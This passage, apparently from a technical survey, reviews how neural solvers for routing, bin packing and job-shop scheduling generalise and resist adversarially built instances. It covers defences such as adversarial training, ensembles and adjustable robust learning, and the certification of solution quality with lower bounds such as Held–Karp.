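Some learned packers also depend on the units of measurement. *GOPT* (2024) presents a policy trained on bins 10 units wide whose performance stayed stable, without retraining, on bins 30, 50 and 100 units wide. The test was mild because the items grew in proportion to the bins, so the packing problem hardly changed. Even so, the other learned packers in the comparison had to be retrained for each bin size, and one could not learn to pack the largest bins.

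*ASAP* (2025) uses one policy to propose a few promising moves and another to choose among them. The proposals carry over to new distributions better than the final choice does, so the method quickly retrains only the second policy on a few new instances. The paper reports better results than earlier methods on three-dimensional packing, the TSP and the CVRP, both with and without retraining. If a solver's shortlist remains good when its top choice is bad, searching the shortlist should also help, as it did for heat-map solvers on the maps built to defeat POMO.

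### Job counts and durations in scheduling

There is less evidence for scheduling. *Curriculum Learning with GNN-based Reinforcement Learning for Job Shop Scheduling* (2026) trains schedulers for instances with 20 to 30 jobs and an equal number of machines, and tests them on instances from 8 × 8 to 30 × 30. Starting with small instances before larger ones shortened the training, especially for 30 × 30. The study still describes generalisation across sizes as a challenge.

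More training on the same data does not necessarily help. *RESCHED* (2026) studies flexible job shops, where an operation can run on any of several machines. It compares a new scheduler with an older one called DANIEL on instances outside the training distribution. When the researchers trained DANIEL for 25 times as long, its results on one family of these instances got worse. A plausible reason is that the extra training fitted DANIEL more closely to its training distribution. By contrast, the researchers switched one version of the new scheduler from training on instances with 10 jobs and 5 machines to instances with 20 jobs and 10 machines, and its results on larger instances improved substantially without more training.

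Operation durations can also differ from those in training. *Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality* (2025) trained schedulers on durations like those in Taillard's benchmark, which run from 1 to 100, while those in Demirkol's benchmark run from 1 to 200. The paper hypothesizes that this explains a difference between its results on the two benchmarks. Dividing all durations by the longest one would remove a pure change of scale without changing the best order of operations. It would not remove a change in the shape of the distribution, such as a few very long operations among many short ones.

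### Why solvers fail away from their training data

A lower score on unfamiliar instances is not enough to explain why a solver did worse. Some studies look for features that correlate with failure, but these may not cause it. Others change the input, the training data or the network and measure the effect.

Rotation tests show that some neural routing solvers depend on absolute coordinates. Rotation is a sound perturbation because it leaves every distance, and therefore the length of the best tour, unchanged. A solver that used only distances would be unaffected. Askari and colleagues rotated each map to six angles and recorded the difference between a solver's largest and smallest gaps. On uniform 100-city maps, the average difference was 1.0 percentage point for LEHD, 1.7 for POMO and 4.8 for the Attention Model. On clustered maps of the same size, the averages were 2.4, 11.6 and 80.0,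 respectively.

The Attention Model's quality on a clustered map depends heavily on the map's orientation. Rotating a square map by 60° also moves its corners outside the original square unless the map is rescaled, so unfamiliar coordinate values may explain part of the effect. A user can reduce the loss in quality by solving several rotated copies and keeping the best tour, which is one of POMO's standard options.

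Askari and colleagues also described the order in which the solvers visit cities. POMO tends to sweep clockwise around its starting city and the Attention Model anticlockwise, and both keep moving between the outer and inner parts of the map. This works fairly well when cities are evenly spread, but on clustered maps it causes needless jumps between clusters. The solvers with the more rigid pattern are also the ones that fail, though so far this is only a correlation.

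After retraining on clustered maps, POMO moved back and forth within each cluster before going on to the next, so the training layout does affect the pattern. Retraining also reduced the gap in tour length on all seven layouts at 500 and 1,000 cities, a result Askari and colleagues emphasise. At 200 cities, it reduced the gap on clustered maps from 14.6% to 7.7% but increased it on the other six layouts.

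LEHD gained more from cluster training. Its gap on clustered 1,000-city maps fell from 9.6% to 2.8%, and on uniform ones from 3.2% to 1.8%. Askari and colleagues hypothesize that cluster training teaches a solver to break a map into smaller problems. Another possibility is that cities within a cluster are about as close together as cities on a large map, so the solver learns to handle short distances.

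LEHD may cope better than POMO because it looks ahead. Askari and colleagues used a *linear probe*, a simple classifier applied to a network's internal numbers, to predict which city LEHD would choose two steps later. The probe was 86% accurate on 100-city maps and 78% accurate on 500-city maps. For the choice three steps later, accuracy was 58% on the smaller maps and 44% on the larger ones. The same probes did much worse on POMO and the Attention Model. Because a probe shows only that information is present, not that the network uses it, the researchers also altered the maps. When LEHD was choosing between two plausible next cities, they moved the cities that would follow the less likely one closer together. LEHD's preference shifted towards that route, while POMO's shifted far less. Random moves had no meaningful effect.

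LEHD therefore uses its look-ahead when it picks the next city, but the experiment did not establish that this explains its robustness on clustered or larger maps. LEHD differs from POMO in training as well as in its ability to plan. It learns by copying near-optimal tours, while POMO learns by trial and error.

Loss of geometric consistency is a weaker explanation. The best tour on a plane never crosses itself and visits the cities on the outer boundary in order. On uniform 1,000-city maps, POMO's tours crossed themselves 156 times on average and LEHD's four times, in line with their optimality gaps. Errors in the boundary order don't follow the gaps, because a tour can visit the boundary cities in order and still take long detours between the cities inside. These errors occurred in 48% of LEHD's tours and only 7% of the Attention Model's, although the Attention Model's tours were far longer.

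Attention may also spread too thin as instances grow. An attention layer uses softmax to divide a fixed total among the cities. Suppose one important city scores 5 points more than every other. Among 99 others it receives 60% of the attention, but among 999 others it receives 13%, although its own score has not changed. This arithmetic shows that dilution could happen, but not that it causes POMO's failures. The evidence from Ba and colleagues is only a correlation. The solvers that handled every instance in their TSP or CVRP tests all narrow the search to fewer candidates. Narrowing the search would counteract the dilution, but it also saves memory and rules out many bad moves.

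MixRoute comes closer to isolating a cause inside the network. Yi and colleagues tested several ways of mixing normalisation methods on their shifted CVRP instances, and the average gaps ranged from 0.88% to 1.68%, compared with 3.17% for POMO. However, they used POMO's published weights instead of retraining it on their own schedule, so differences in training could explain part of the improvement.

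How the network records a customer's position in a route may also matter for solvers that repeatedly read or revise a partial or complete route. Hua, Berto and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Positional Encoding for Neural Vehicle Routing*, found that the longest leg of a near-optimal CVRP route was about 27 times the shortest with 100 customers and 72 times with 500. Numbering the stops 1, 2, 3 treats all these legs as equally long, and the mismatch grows with instance size. Hua and colleagues replaced the numbers with the distance travelled so far and added each customer's direction from the depot. They report that this improved solutions under distribution shift as well as on ordinary instances.

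## Experiments with defences

Retraining a solver on the instances that defeat it can help explain why it failed. If the same network then handles those instances, its original training data probably did not cover them. If it still fails, the network may be too small or badly designed, or the retraining may have been too brief or too mild. A fair experiment needs a control that gets the same amount of extra training without the adversarial instances, because extra training alone can improve a solver.

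### Adversarial training

Adversarial training combines the attack and the defence in one optimisation problem:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\max_{\tilde{x}\in G(x)}\ \ell(\tilde{x};\theta)\right].$$

θ stands for the network's weights, *x* for a clean instance, *G*(*x*) for the altered copies the perturbation model allows, and ℓ for a loss that grows as the solver does worse. The inner maximisation is the attack, and the outer minimisation adjusts the weights to keep the loss small even on the worst altered copy.

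Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly, so training alternates between taking a few attack steps against the current network and updating its weights on the resulting instances. Each round needs new attacks because a network that has learned to handle one bad arrangement of cities may still fail on another. The attack steps add a lot of computation, so the experiments on NeuroSAT and POMO started from networks already trained on clean instances.

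Adversarial training improved NeuroSAT, the satisfiability network, only slightly. Geisler and colleagues trained it for ten more epochs after the usual 60 and altered 5% of the training formulas. In satisfiable formulas, they changed at most 1% of the literals, because stronger attacks during training harmed the network. Their control was a NeuroSAT trained on 10% more clean formulas. The table gives accuracy in per cent. SATLIB is a public collection of benchmark formulas.

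| Test formulas | Ordinary training | 10% more data | Adversarial fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 40 variables, clean | 89.1 | 89.1 | 89.6 |
| 10 to 40 variables, attacked | 50.0 | 49.6 | 54.0 |
| 50 to 100 variables, clean | 81.1 | 81.2 | 82.7 |
| 50 to 100 variables, attacked | 39.4 | 37.9 | 44.4 |
| 100 to 300 variables, clean | 64.4 | 65.3 | 67.0 |
| SATLIB | 66.1 | 66.2 | 63.7 |

The control did no better under attack than ordinary training, so the gain came from the attacked formulas and not from extra data. Accuracy on clean formulas also rose slightly, even on formulas much larger than those in training. The drop on SATLIB is smaller than the variation between training runs, so it may be due to chance.

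Fine-tuning recovered only about a tenth of the accuracy lost to the attack. Geisler and colleagues take this as a sign that the network is not expressive enough. The experiment is a weak test of that idea, because 95% of the training formulas were unaltered and the test attack could change five times as many literals in satisfiable formulas as the training attack.

POMO, the constructive routing solver, recovered almost completely after retraining. Zhou and colleagues retrained it on maps attacked with a single gradient step, then ran new attacks on the retrained network. The table gives the average gaps before and after.

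| Problem | Clean, before | Clean, after | Attacked, before | Attacked, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSP, 100 cities | 0.144% | 0.365% | 35.8% | 0.330% |
| TSP, 200 cities | 0.736% | 2.15% | 63.5% | 1.15% |
| CVRP, 100 customers | 1.21% | 1.46% | 3.98% | 0.94% |
| CVRP, 200 customers | 2.12% | 3.25% | 16.2% | 1.44% |

For the 200-city TSP, POMO had first trained on 300 million clean maps, and adversarial training needed only 2.5 million more to make it solve the attacked maps well. The network's size and design did not change, which is strong evidence that poor coverage in the training data caused the original failure.

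After retraining, the attacked maps were slightly easier for POMO than clean ones. Either the solver has become very robust or a single gradient step no longer finds its weak points. The retrained network also had a gap of only 0.390% on the maps that the original POMO had solved poorly, so it has learned to handle those. A longer attack or a black-box search might still find new maps that it solves poorly.

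Retraining made clean tours worse on all four problems. For the 100-city TSP, it widened the gap by 0.22 percentage points on clean maps and narrowed it by about 35 points on the kind of map where the original POMO performed badly. Retraining therefore lowers the average gap only if more than about one map in 160 is of that kind.

### What causes the loss on clean maps

In Geisler and colleagues' theory, accuracy and robustness need not trade off if the attack is sound and the network is expressive enough. POMO's loss of accuracy doesn't contradict this, since POMO is far from a perfect solver. Zhou and colleagues attribute the loss mainly to limited capacity, meaning that the network cannot represent a good strategy for clean and attacked maps at once.

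To test the capacity explanation, researchers adversarially trained three copies of POMO separately, ran all three on each map and kept the shortest tour. For the 100-city TSP, this lowered the gap on clean maps from 0.365% to 0.255% and the gap on maps built against the original POMO from 0.390% to 0.295%. The improvement fits the capacity explanation, but the best of three tours would usually be shorter than a single tour even if capacity were not the problem.

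Enlarging a single network tests more directly whether it has too few parameters. Zhou and colleagues trained a POMO with 18 encoder layers and 3.64 million parameters, compared with about 1 million in the standard version. After adversarial training, its gaps were 0.335% on clean maps and 0.406% on attacked ones, almost the same as for the standard network. Three small networks did better with fewer parameters in total. Zhou and colleagues suggest that separate networks can learn different strategies, and that choosing the best of their tours takes advantage of this. This is evidence against a simple shortage of parameters, unless the larger network needed more training than it got.

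Another possible explanation is that POMO lost some of its skill on clean maps because Zhou and colleagues retrained it on attacked maps alone. They also tested hardness-adaptive curriculum (HAC), a training method from Zhang and colleagues, whose attack they were using. HAC trains on a mixture of clean and attacked maps and gives harder maps more weight. With three networks, HAC had a clean gap of 0.135%, compared with 0.255% for training on attacked maps alone, but its gap on the maps built against the original POMO was slightly larger, at 0.344% compared with 0.295%. For 200 cities, the clean gap was 0.683% with HAC and 1.88% with attacked maps alone.

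HAC differs from plain adversarial training in both its weighting and its data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the clean maps. It does show that much of the drop in performance on clean maps can be avoided without larger networks. NeuroSAT was fine-tuned on mostly clean formulas, and its accuracy on clean formulas did not fall.

Training settings also affect robustness. In a sensitivity test on a more elaborate ensemble, replacing the Adam optimiser with plain stochastic gradient descent raised the gap on attacked maps from 0.255% to 3.316%, while the gap on clean maps rose only from 0.111% to 0.146%. The networks had the same capacity in both runs. A solver that stays vulnerable after adversarial training may therefore have been trained badly, so NeuroSAT's small recovery is weaker evidence that it lacks expressiveness.

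### An ensemble that divides the training instances

That ensemble is the collaborative neural framework (CNF), Zhou and colleagues' own defence. It also starts from three copies of a trained POMO and keeps the shortest tour they produce, but it trains the copies together so that each can specialise.

For every clean map, CNF builds three *local* attacks, one against each network, and a *global* attack, which at every step targets whichever network currently has the shortest tour. Suppose the three tours have lengths 8.0, 8.3 and 9.1. The user receives the tour of length 8.0, so worsening only the third network's tour would do no harm. The global attack therefore targets the first network until another network's tour becomes the shortest, then switches to that network.

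In the main experiments, however, the attack took only one step, so it could not switch networks. Apart from random variation, a one-step global attack produces the same map as the local attack on the best network, so its main effect would be to add more of those maps to the training pool.

A small network called the *router* assigns maps to the three networks for training. With the usual batch of 64 clean maps, the pool also contains 192 local attacks and 64 global ones. The router takes as input each map and the tour lengths the three networks achieved on it, and scores every pairing of a map with a network. Each network then trains on the 64 maps that scored highest for it. A map may go to several networks or to none.

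The router learns by reinforcement, and its reward is the reduction in the shortest of the three tour lengths after the networks have trained. If that length falls from 8.0 to 7.9 on a map, the reward is 0.1, and the router becomes more likely to make similar assignments. The equal quotas prevent one network from taking most of the maps and leaving the others undertrained. Once training ends, the router is no longer needed.

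The table compares defences that each use three networks on the 100-city TSP. In the greedy version of CNF, each network trains on the maps that are hardest for it.

| Defence | Clean maps | Maps built against the original POMO | Maps built against the defended solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked maps only | 0.255% | 0.295% | 0.243% |
| HAC | 0.135% | 0.344% | 0.316% |
| CNF, greedy assignment | 0.187% | 0.314% | 0.280% |
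| CNF with router | 0.118% | 0.236% | 0.217% |

CNF has the smallest gap in every column, and its gap on clean maps is below the original POMO's 0.144%. However, CNF uses three networks and POMO uses one, so the lower gap doesn't prove that CNF improves an individual network. One of the three specialised in clean maps and another in attacked ones. Removing the router did more harm than removing the global attack.

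Training CNF takes about 85 hours, compared with 32 for training three networks separately on attacked maps. Most of the extra time goes into building the global attacks, and the router adds little. CNF's advantage doesn't come from longer training, because when Zhou and colleagues gave the separate networks about as much time as CNF, the networks' gaps only fell to 0.246% on clean maps and 0.278% on attacked ones. CNF also did better than nine separately trained networks.

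### Adjustable training for packing

In online packing, training only on attacked sequences also makes a solver worse on ordinary ones. *Adjustable Robust Reinforcement Learning for Online 3D Bin Packing* proposes a method, AR2L, that lets the user choose how much weight to give the worst case. If η(π, *P*ᵒ) is the average utilisation of a packing policy π on ordinary sequences and η(π, *P*ʷ) is its average against the reordering attacker, AR2L aims to maximise

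$$\eta(\pi,P^{o})+\alpha\,\eta(\pi,P^{w}),\qquad 0<\alpha\le 1.$$

Suppose one packer fills 77% of the bin on ordinary sequences and 42% under attack, while another fills 72% and 59%. If the score is the ordinary percentage plus α times the percentage under attack, the first packer scores higher at α = 0.1 (81.2 against 77.9), but the second scores higher at α = 1 (131 against 119). The two score equally at α ≈ 0.3.

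The exact version of AR2L trains three networks in turn: the attacker, a *mixture* network and the packer. The mixture network also reorders the boxes, but it receives the same reward as the packer, minus one penalty for departing from the original order and another, weighted by α, for departing from the attacker's choices. The packer trains on the resulting sequences, which lie between ordinary and worst-case ones. An approximate version omits the mixture network to save computation, but generally does worse.

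A theorem motivates this design. For any mixture, it guarantees a score of at least (1 + α) times the packer's average utilisation on the mixture, minus a penalty that grows with the mixture's distance from the ordinary and attacked sequences. The penalty's formula divides by (1 − γ)², where γ is a discount on later rewards. But the packing problem uses γ = 1, which makes the denominator zero, so the theorem guarantees nothing there and the support for AR2L comes from its experiments.

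The next table gives average utilisation in per cent under three kinds of training for PCT, the neural packer whose performance dropped most under reordering. RARL, an established robust reinforcement learning method, trains the packer only on the attacker's sequences. The AR2L figures are for the exact version with α = 1. Each packer can observe as many upcoming boxes as its attacker.

| Visible boxes | Ordinary training: no attack / attack | RARL: no attack / attack | AR2L: no attack / attack |
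|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 76.2 / 64.9 | 74.6 / 66.7 | 77.4 / 66.5 |
| 10 | 76.4 / 55.7 | 74.3 / 63.3 | 76.0 / 63.8 |
| 15 | 76.8 / 48.6 | 73.2 / 58.7 | 76.6 / 58.5 |
| 20 | 77.0 / 41.9 | 72.0 / 58.7 | 76.1 / 58.5 |

AR2L matches RARL under attack and avoids most of RARL's loss on ordinary sequences. With 20 visible boxes, RARL loses 5 points of utilisation on these sequences and AR2L loses less than 1. RARL would therefore raise average utilisation only if an attacker reordered more than about 23% of the sequences, while for AR2L the threshold is about 5%. As with POMO, keeping the training data close to ordinary instances preserves performance on them, and the packer needs no extra capacity for this.

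With five visible boxes, AR2L outperforms ordinary training even when there is no attack. Pan and colleagues explain that mildly altered sequences make the packer more versatile, while strongly altered ones pull it away from the sequences it usually receives. This is consistent with RARL's loss, which grows as more boxes become visible to the attacker.

CPPO, another method in the comparison, constrains the packer's worst results during training. With 20 visible boxes, it raised utilisation under attack from 41.9% to 45.8%, a much smaller gain than training on the attacker's sequences gave. This is probably because ordinary sequences, even unlucky ones, rarely resemble the attacker's order.

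The best defence recovers only about half of the loss caused by the strongest attack. Some of the remaining loss is probably unavoidable, because the attacker can withhold the boxes that would fit best.

### Search after the network

A search procedure that corrects the network's mistakes can also make a solver more robust without retraining. On the maps built against POMO, the heat-map solver DIMES with tree search had a gap of 0.19%, up from 0.05% on clean maps. CNF's gap on the same maps was 0.236%, so DIMES with tree search did slightly better without adversarial training. It took 2.5 minutes for 1,000 maps, compared with 0.3 minutes for CNF's three networks on one graphics card. The comparison slightly favours DIMES, because the maps were not built to defeat DIMES and its search.

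Running a network several times can work as a defence too. Zhou and colleagues also defended MatNet, a neural solver for one-way routing, against the edge edits of *ROCO* on 20-city instances.

| Solver | One attempt: clean | One attempt: attacked | 16 attempts: clean | 16 attempts: attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MatNet | 0.784% | 0.931% | 0.056% | 0.053% |
| MatNet, trained on attacked instances | 0.817% | 0.827% | 0.072% | 0.046% |
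| CNF, three networks | 0.246% | 0.278% | 0.022% | 0.015% |

Making 16 attempts on varied copies of each instance and keeping the best tour reduces undefended MatNet's gap more than CNF does with one attempt per network. The 16 attempts take about 5 seconds for 1,000 instances, while CNF takes 1.5 seconds. The attack was weak here, so the defences had little lost performance to recover.

Zhou and colleagues raise an objection from a position paper by Xia and colleagues (2024) that tree search may do well whatever the network predicts. The results for DIMES are consistent with this. With greedy decoding, its gap rose from 14.7% to 19.3% on the attacked maps, so the network's scores did get worse, but tree search compensated for most of the decline.

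A useful control would run the same search with a blank heat map on both clean and attacked maps. If the gaps were no larger than with the trained heat map, the search alone would account for the results. Knowing this would help someone decide whether to improve the network or the search, and it matters for new problems where nobody has yet designed a good search. It might not matter to a delivery company, which receives the final tour and not the scores.

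Classical solvers are a demanding benchmark for these defences. Concorde solved the 1,000 attacked 100-city maps exactly in 0.3 minutes on 32 processor cores, about the time CNF needed for its approximate tours. Defended networks have a clearer use in capacitated routing, where HGS took 14.6 minutes for 1,000 attacked instances with 100 customers, while CNF took 0.3 minutes and came within 0.73% of HGS's results. A company could also use the network first and a classical solver only for doubtful instances, but it would need a way to recognise them.

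### Attacks and shifts absent from training

Zhou and colleagues attacked the defended POMO with the same method they had used to train it, and Pan and colleagues likewise used reordering for both training and attack. A solver may pass such tests and still fail on other unfamiliar instances. To check for this, Zhou and colleagues trained every network on 100-city TSP maps, then tested it on maps from two other layouts and two other sizes. The *rotation* layout turns a random group of cities about the origin, and the *explosion* layout moves cities away from a random point, leaving a hole.

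| Solver | Rotation, 100 | Explosion, 100 | Uniform, 200 | Rotation, 200 | Explosion, 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original POMO | 0.471% | 0.238% | 1.66% | 2.94% | 2.59% |
| Attacked maps only, three networks | 0.508% | 0.263% | 2.36% | 3.18% | 2.69% |
| HAC, three networks | 0.204% | 0.107% | 1.41% | 2.18% | 1.72% |
| CNF, three networks | 0.193% | 0.084% | 1.38% | 2.06% | 1.67% |

Training only on attacked maps made POMO worse on all of these tests, even when three networks trained this way were compared with one original network. The training protected only against the kind of map the attack produces. HAC and CNF, which keep clean maps in training, improved on the original POMO in every test and differed little from each other. Three networks trained only on clean maps would be the natural control for both, since some of the improvement comes from choosing the best of three tours.

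Results on public benchmark maps vary more. On bier127, a map with 127 cities, the original POMO had a gap of 12.48%, and training on attacked maps reduced it to 0.27%. On pr107, with 107 cities, the same training raised the gap from 0.85% to 7.94%. CNF's gaps were 0.47% on bier127 and 0.94% on pr107. The retrained POMO's gap under fresh attacks averaged about 0.3%, which did not indicate that it would perform so poorly on pr107.

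Similar evidence exists for multi-objective solvers. After Liu and colleagues retrained PMOCO on attacked instances and 10,000 clean ones per epoch, it improved greatly on clustered maps that the attack had not produced. But Li and colleagues found that a solver trained with Zhang and colleagues' method still failed on maps with large empty spaces between clusters. Adversarial training seems to help a solver handle more kinds of instances, but not all kinds.

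In packing, RfMDP can protect a solver against an attacker it has not seen, but not reliably. It estimates worst-case results from ordinary sequences by assuming that the probabilities of future events could shift by a limited amount. With 20 visible boxes, it raised PCT's utilisation under attack from 41.9% to 54.4% but lowered it by about 3 points on ordinary sequences. With five visible boxes, it slightly lowered PCT's utilisation both with and without an attack.

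In *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks*, Ahmed (2026) studied a related problem by training four simulated robots to reach their goals on an 8 × 8 grid without colliding. The robots use copies of one network, and each sees only the cells around it. The attacks use gradient-based changes or three types of sensor noise to alter what the robots see, across 21 settings in total.

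The undefended robots reached their goals 95.8% of the time with clean observations but only 2.5% of the time in the worst setting. Adversarial training raised the worst result to 59.2%. Further training to keep the robots' choices stable under random noise raised it to 77.5%, with 95.0% success on clean observations. Averaged over all 21 settings, the further training added only 2.4 percentage points, so most of its benefit was in the hardest cases. Both training methods also use some random noise, so these robots had already encountered some noise before the noise tests.

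Ahmed also found that computing attacks against the network as it changed during training made the robots settle too early on rigid behaviour. Attacks computed against a fixed copy of the original network worked better. But POMO's training succeeded with attacks on the current network at every step, so neither choice is best for every solver.

The robots' defence relies on the fact that the attack falsifies the observation but leaves the real grid unchanged. The right move stays the same, so it makes sense to train the network to ignore the alteration. Routing lacks this property because moving a customer can change the best route. The robots' method would suit a scheduler that receives noisy estimates of fixed job durations better than one whose jobs have actually become longer.

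Changing a solver's design may help with shifts that were absent from training. The normalisation in MixRoute helped with shifts in customer layout, but not in the width of time windows. *TRCM* (Jian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) added a component to POMO that predicts which customers belong on the same vehicle's route. When choosing the next customer, the solver favours those that the component groups with customers already on the route.

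Jian and colleagues tested this on 500 versions of one map with the same locations but randomly reassigned demands, and solution costs varied less than the original POMO's. On ordinary instances with 100 customers, the gap fell from 2.11% to 1.99%. With 50 customers, the component helped when the solver ran once on each instance but made results worse when it also solved eight transformed copies. The component learned from a million instances with high-quality routes, so the improvement may come from the extra supervision as well as the design. An attack that changes demands to defeat the new solver would be a harder test than random reassignment.

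## Certifying the quality of a solution

A company that uses a neural solver for speed and keeps a classical one in reserve needs to know which of the neural solver's answers to distrust. A program can confirm in a fraction of a second that a tour visits each of 100 cities once, that no machine runs two operations at the same time, or that no two items overlap. Showing that an answer is close to the best possible is much harder, because it requires proving that no other solution is much better.

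Chen, Zhang and Qian (2026), in *Neural Certificate Pricing for Combinatorial Optimization Problems*, point out that the same asymmetry defines NP. Calling a tour the shortest means answering "no" when asked whether a shorter one exists, and unless NP equals coNP, some such answers have no short proof. Many instances do have short proofs of optimality, though.

People use the word "guarantee" for claims of different strength. A masked solver guarantees *feasibility*, which means that its tour is legal but may be any length. A *certificate* makes a claim about one solution to one instance, for example that this tour is at most 3.2% longer than the shortest. A *region guarantee* also covers inputs that nobody has tried, for example by stating that the solver's tour is at most 5% longer than the shortest on every map within a certain distance of this one. Only a region guarantee proves in advance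 that an attack will fail. But a certificate is often enough in practice, because a user can compute one for whatever instance arrives, attacked or not.

### Lower bounds for tours, schedules and packings

A certificate pairs a solution with a *lower bound*, a number that the cost of every solution provably equals or exceeds. If the solution costs *C* and the lower bound is *B*, the optimum is at least *B*, so

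$$\frac{C-\mathrm{OPT}}{\mathrm{OPT}}\le\frac{C-B}{B}.$$

The right-hand side is the certified gap. Calculating it doesn't require knowing the optimum or trusting the solver. It is never smaller than the true gap, so an attacker cannot make a bad tour pass for a good one.

Held and Karp published the standard lower bound for the TSP in 1970. It uses *1-trees*, which consist of a spanning tree on all cities except one, plus two roads connecting the remaining city to the tree. The shortest 1-tree combines a minimum spanning tree with the remaining city's two shortest roads. Every tour is a 1-tree, since removing one city from a tour leaves a path through all the others, so the shortest 1-tree cannot be longer than the shortest tour.

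Suppose four villages each lie 1 km from a hub, and all the roads between them run through the hub, so any two villages are 2 km apart. The shortest tour of the hub and the villages is 8 km long. The shortest 1-tree is only 6 km long because it uses all four 1 km links to the hub, while a tour can use only two. Held and Karp correct for this by penalizing links to overused cities. Adding 1 km to each link between the hub and a village lengthens every tour by 2 km. Every link is then 2 km long, and a 1-tree has five links, so its length is 10 km. Subtracting the added 2 km gives a lower bound of 8 km, which proves that the 8 km tour is optimal.

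In general, if *c*ᵢⱼ is the distance between cities *i* and *j*, and θᵢ is the penalty at city *i*, the bound is

$$B(\theta)=\min_{T}\sum_{(i,j)\in T}\big(c_{ij}+\theta_i+\theta_j\big)-2\sum_i\theta_i,$$

where *T* ranges over all 1-trees. On random maps, good penalties usually bring the bound to within about 1% of the optimum. If a neural solver returns a tour of length 7.95 and the bound is 7.70, the tour is at most 3.2% too long. If the optimum is 7.76, the average for random 100-city maps, the true gap is 2.4%.

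In job-shop scheduling, the makespan is at least the total duration of the operations on the busiest machine. If that total is 920 minutes, a schedule with a makespan of 1,012 minutes is at most 10% above the optimum. The total duration of the longest job is another lower bound, and the user can take whichever is larger.

In packing, the total volume of the items divided by the volume of a bin, rounded up, is a lower bound on the number of bins needed. Items that would fill 36.4 bins need at least 37, so a packing that uses 40 is at most 8.1% above the optimum.

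### Weak bounds

All three solutions in the next table are optimal, but their certified gaps depend on the bound.

| Solution | Simple bound | Certified gap | Better bound | Certified gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tour of length 62 | 50 | 24% | 59 | 5.1% |
| Schedule for jobs A and B, 7 hours | 6 | 17% | 7 | 0% |
| 100 items of size 0.501 in 100 bins | 51 | 96% | 100 | 0% |

The tour is an example from *Learning Lagrangian Multipliers for the Travelling Salesman Problem* (2023), in which penalties raise the 1-tree bound from 50 to 59. The schedule is the earlier two-job example with B going first. Machine 2 has six hours of work, and each job must first spend at least an hour on machine 1, so machine 2 cannot finish before hour 7. In the packing, two items that are each larger than half a bin cannot share one, so 100 such items need 100 bins, although their total volume would fill only about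 50.

The certified gap combines the solver's error with the weakness of the bound:

$$C-B=(C-\mathrm{OPT})+(\mathrm{OPT}-B).$$

A user who knows only the solution's cost *C* and the lower bound *B* cannot tell how much of the gap between them is due to a suboptimal solution and how much to a loose bound. If a tour has length 110 and the bound is 100, the tour may be optimal, or it may be up to 10% longer than the optimum.

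An attacker can widen the certified gap without making the solver perform worse. When 100 items have size 0.5 and bins have capacity 1, a packing with 50 bins matches the volume bound. If every item grows to 0.501, no two items fit in one bin, and the certified gap of even the best packing jumps to 96%. An experimenter who counted every large certified gap as a failure would blame the solver for a weakness of the volume bound.

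The reordering attack on online packing raises the same difficulty. The only simple upper bound on utilisation is a full bin. When the neural packer PCT fills 40.5% of the bin under attack, this bound establishes only that no packer could have filled more than about 2.5 times as much.

Published gaps for capacitated routing, such as those of Zhou and colleagues, can understate the true gap because they are measured against the heuristic HGS, whose routes may not be optimal. If a solver's routes have a total length of 105, HGS's routes total 102, and a lower bound is 98, the true gap lies between 2.9% and 7.1%. Reporting both figures would show how much of the gap is certain.

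### Approximation ratios

An *approximation ratio* is a proven limit on how far an algorithm's solutions can be from the optimum on any instance. Because it must cover the worst instance, it can be loose on others. Christofides' algorithm, a classical method for the TSP, never returns a tour more than 50% longer than the optimum, provided that a direct road is never longer than a detour. On random maps its tours are typically about 10% longer, and a 1-tree lower bound computed for each map can certify a gap nearly that small.

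Graham's scheduling example shows the same difference. If each free machine starts the first ready task on a list, the schedule on *m* identical machines is at most 2 − 1/*m* times as long as the optimal one, or at most 75% longer with four machines. Graham's four-machine schedule ended at hour 15. Task 9 lasts nine hours and must wait for task 1, which lasts three, so no schedule can end before hour 12. This schedule is therefore certified to be at most 25% longer than optimal.

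Neural solvers such as POMO have no useful approximation ratio, but a user can get a guarantee by also running an algorithm that has one and keeping the better solution. If that algorithm were Christofides', the tour kept would never be more than 50% longer than optimal, even on attacked maps. This protection would be modest, since POMO's average gap under the gradient attack was 36% on 100-city maps and the guarantee alone would rule out only the worse cases there. It would rule out more at 200 cities, where the average gap was 63%.

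An attacker can also invalidate approximation ratios that assume the triangle inequality, meaning that a detour never costs less than the direct road. The edge edits in *ROCO* halve the cost of some one-way roads, which can break this assumption. A lower bound calculated from the altered costs remains valid.

For some problems, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a good approximation ratio unless P = NP. *CASP* (Li and Hai, 2026) cites this result for Set Cover, where the guaranteed factor cannot be noticeably better than ln *n* for *n* elements, or about 6.2 for 507 elements. A certificate for a single instance can still be much tighter, because it does not have to hold for the hardest instances of that size.

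### Learned bounds

Finding good penalties for a 1-tree normally takes many rounds of adjustment. *Learning Lagrangian Multipliers for the Travelling Salesman Problem* trains a network to predict them directly. Training raises the bound by gradient ascent, so it needs no optimal tours. A bad prediction cannot make the bound false. In the example with the hub, a penalty of 10 km instead of 1 km gives a lower bound of −1 km, which is correct but useless.

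*Neural Dual Bounds* (Vyas, Malhotra et al., 2026) achieves the same property for a different NP-hard problem, that of finding the most probable state of a probabilistic model. The method divides the model into overlapping parts and adds up the best score each part could achieve alone. Because the parts may assign different values to the variables they share, this sum is an upper bound on the best overall score. A neural network tightens the bound by moving score between neighbouring parts. Its architecture subtracts from one part whatever it adds to the other, so the total for any complete state stays the same and the bound is valid even if the network is untrained or an adversary chooses its outputs.

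Training affects only how tight the bound is. One pass of the network takes less than 0.4 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, and a classical method can then improve the network's output. After ten rounds of improvement, starting from that output gave a bound at least as tight as the usual starting point did in every trial on 11 of 15 benchmark models.

A network that only predicts the optimal value offers no such protection. If it predicts that the shortest tour is 7.9 long when the true length is 7.7, a certificate based on that prediction is false. Statistical calibration can add a safety margin that makes such errors rare, but it still permits some, as Vyas and colleagues note. Calibration also relies on new instances resembling the data used to set the margin, and an attacker deliberately chooses instances that differ from that data.

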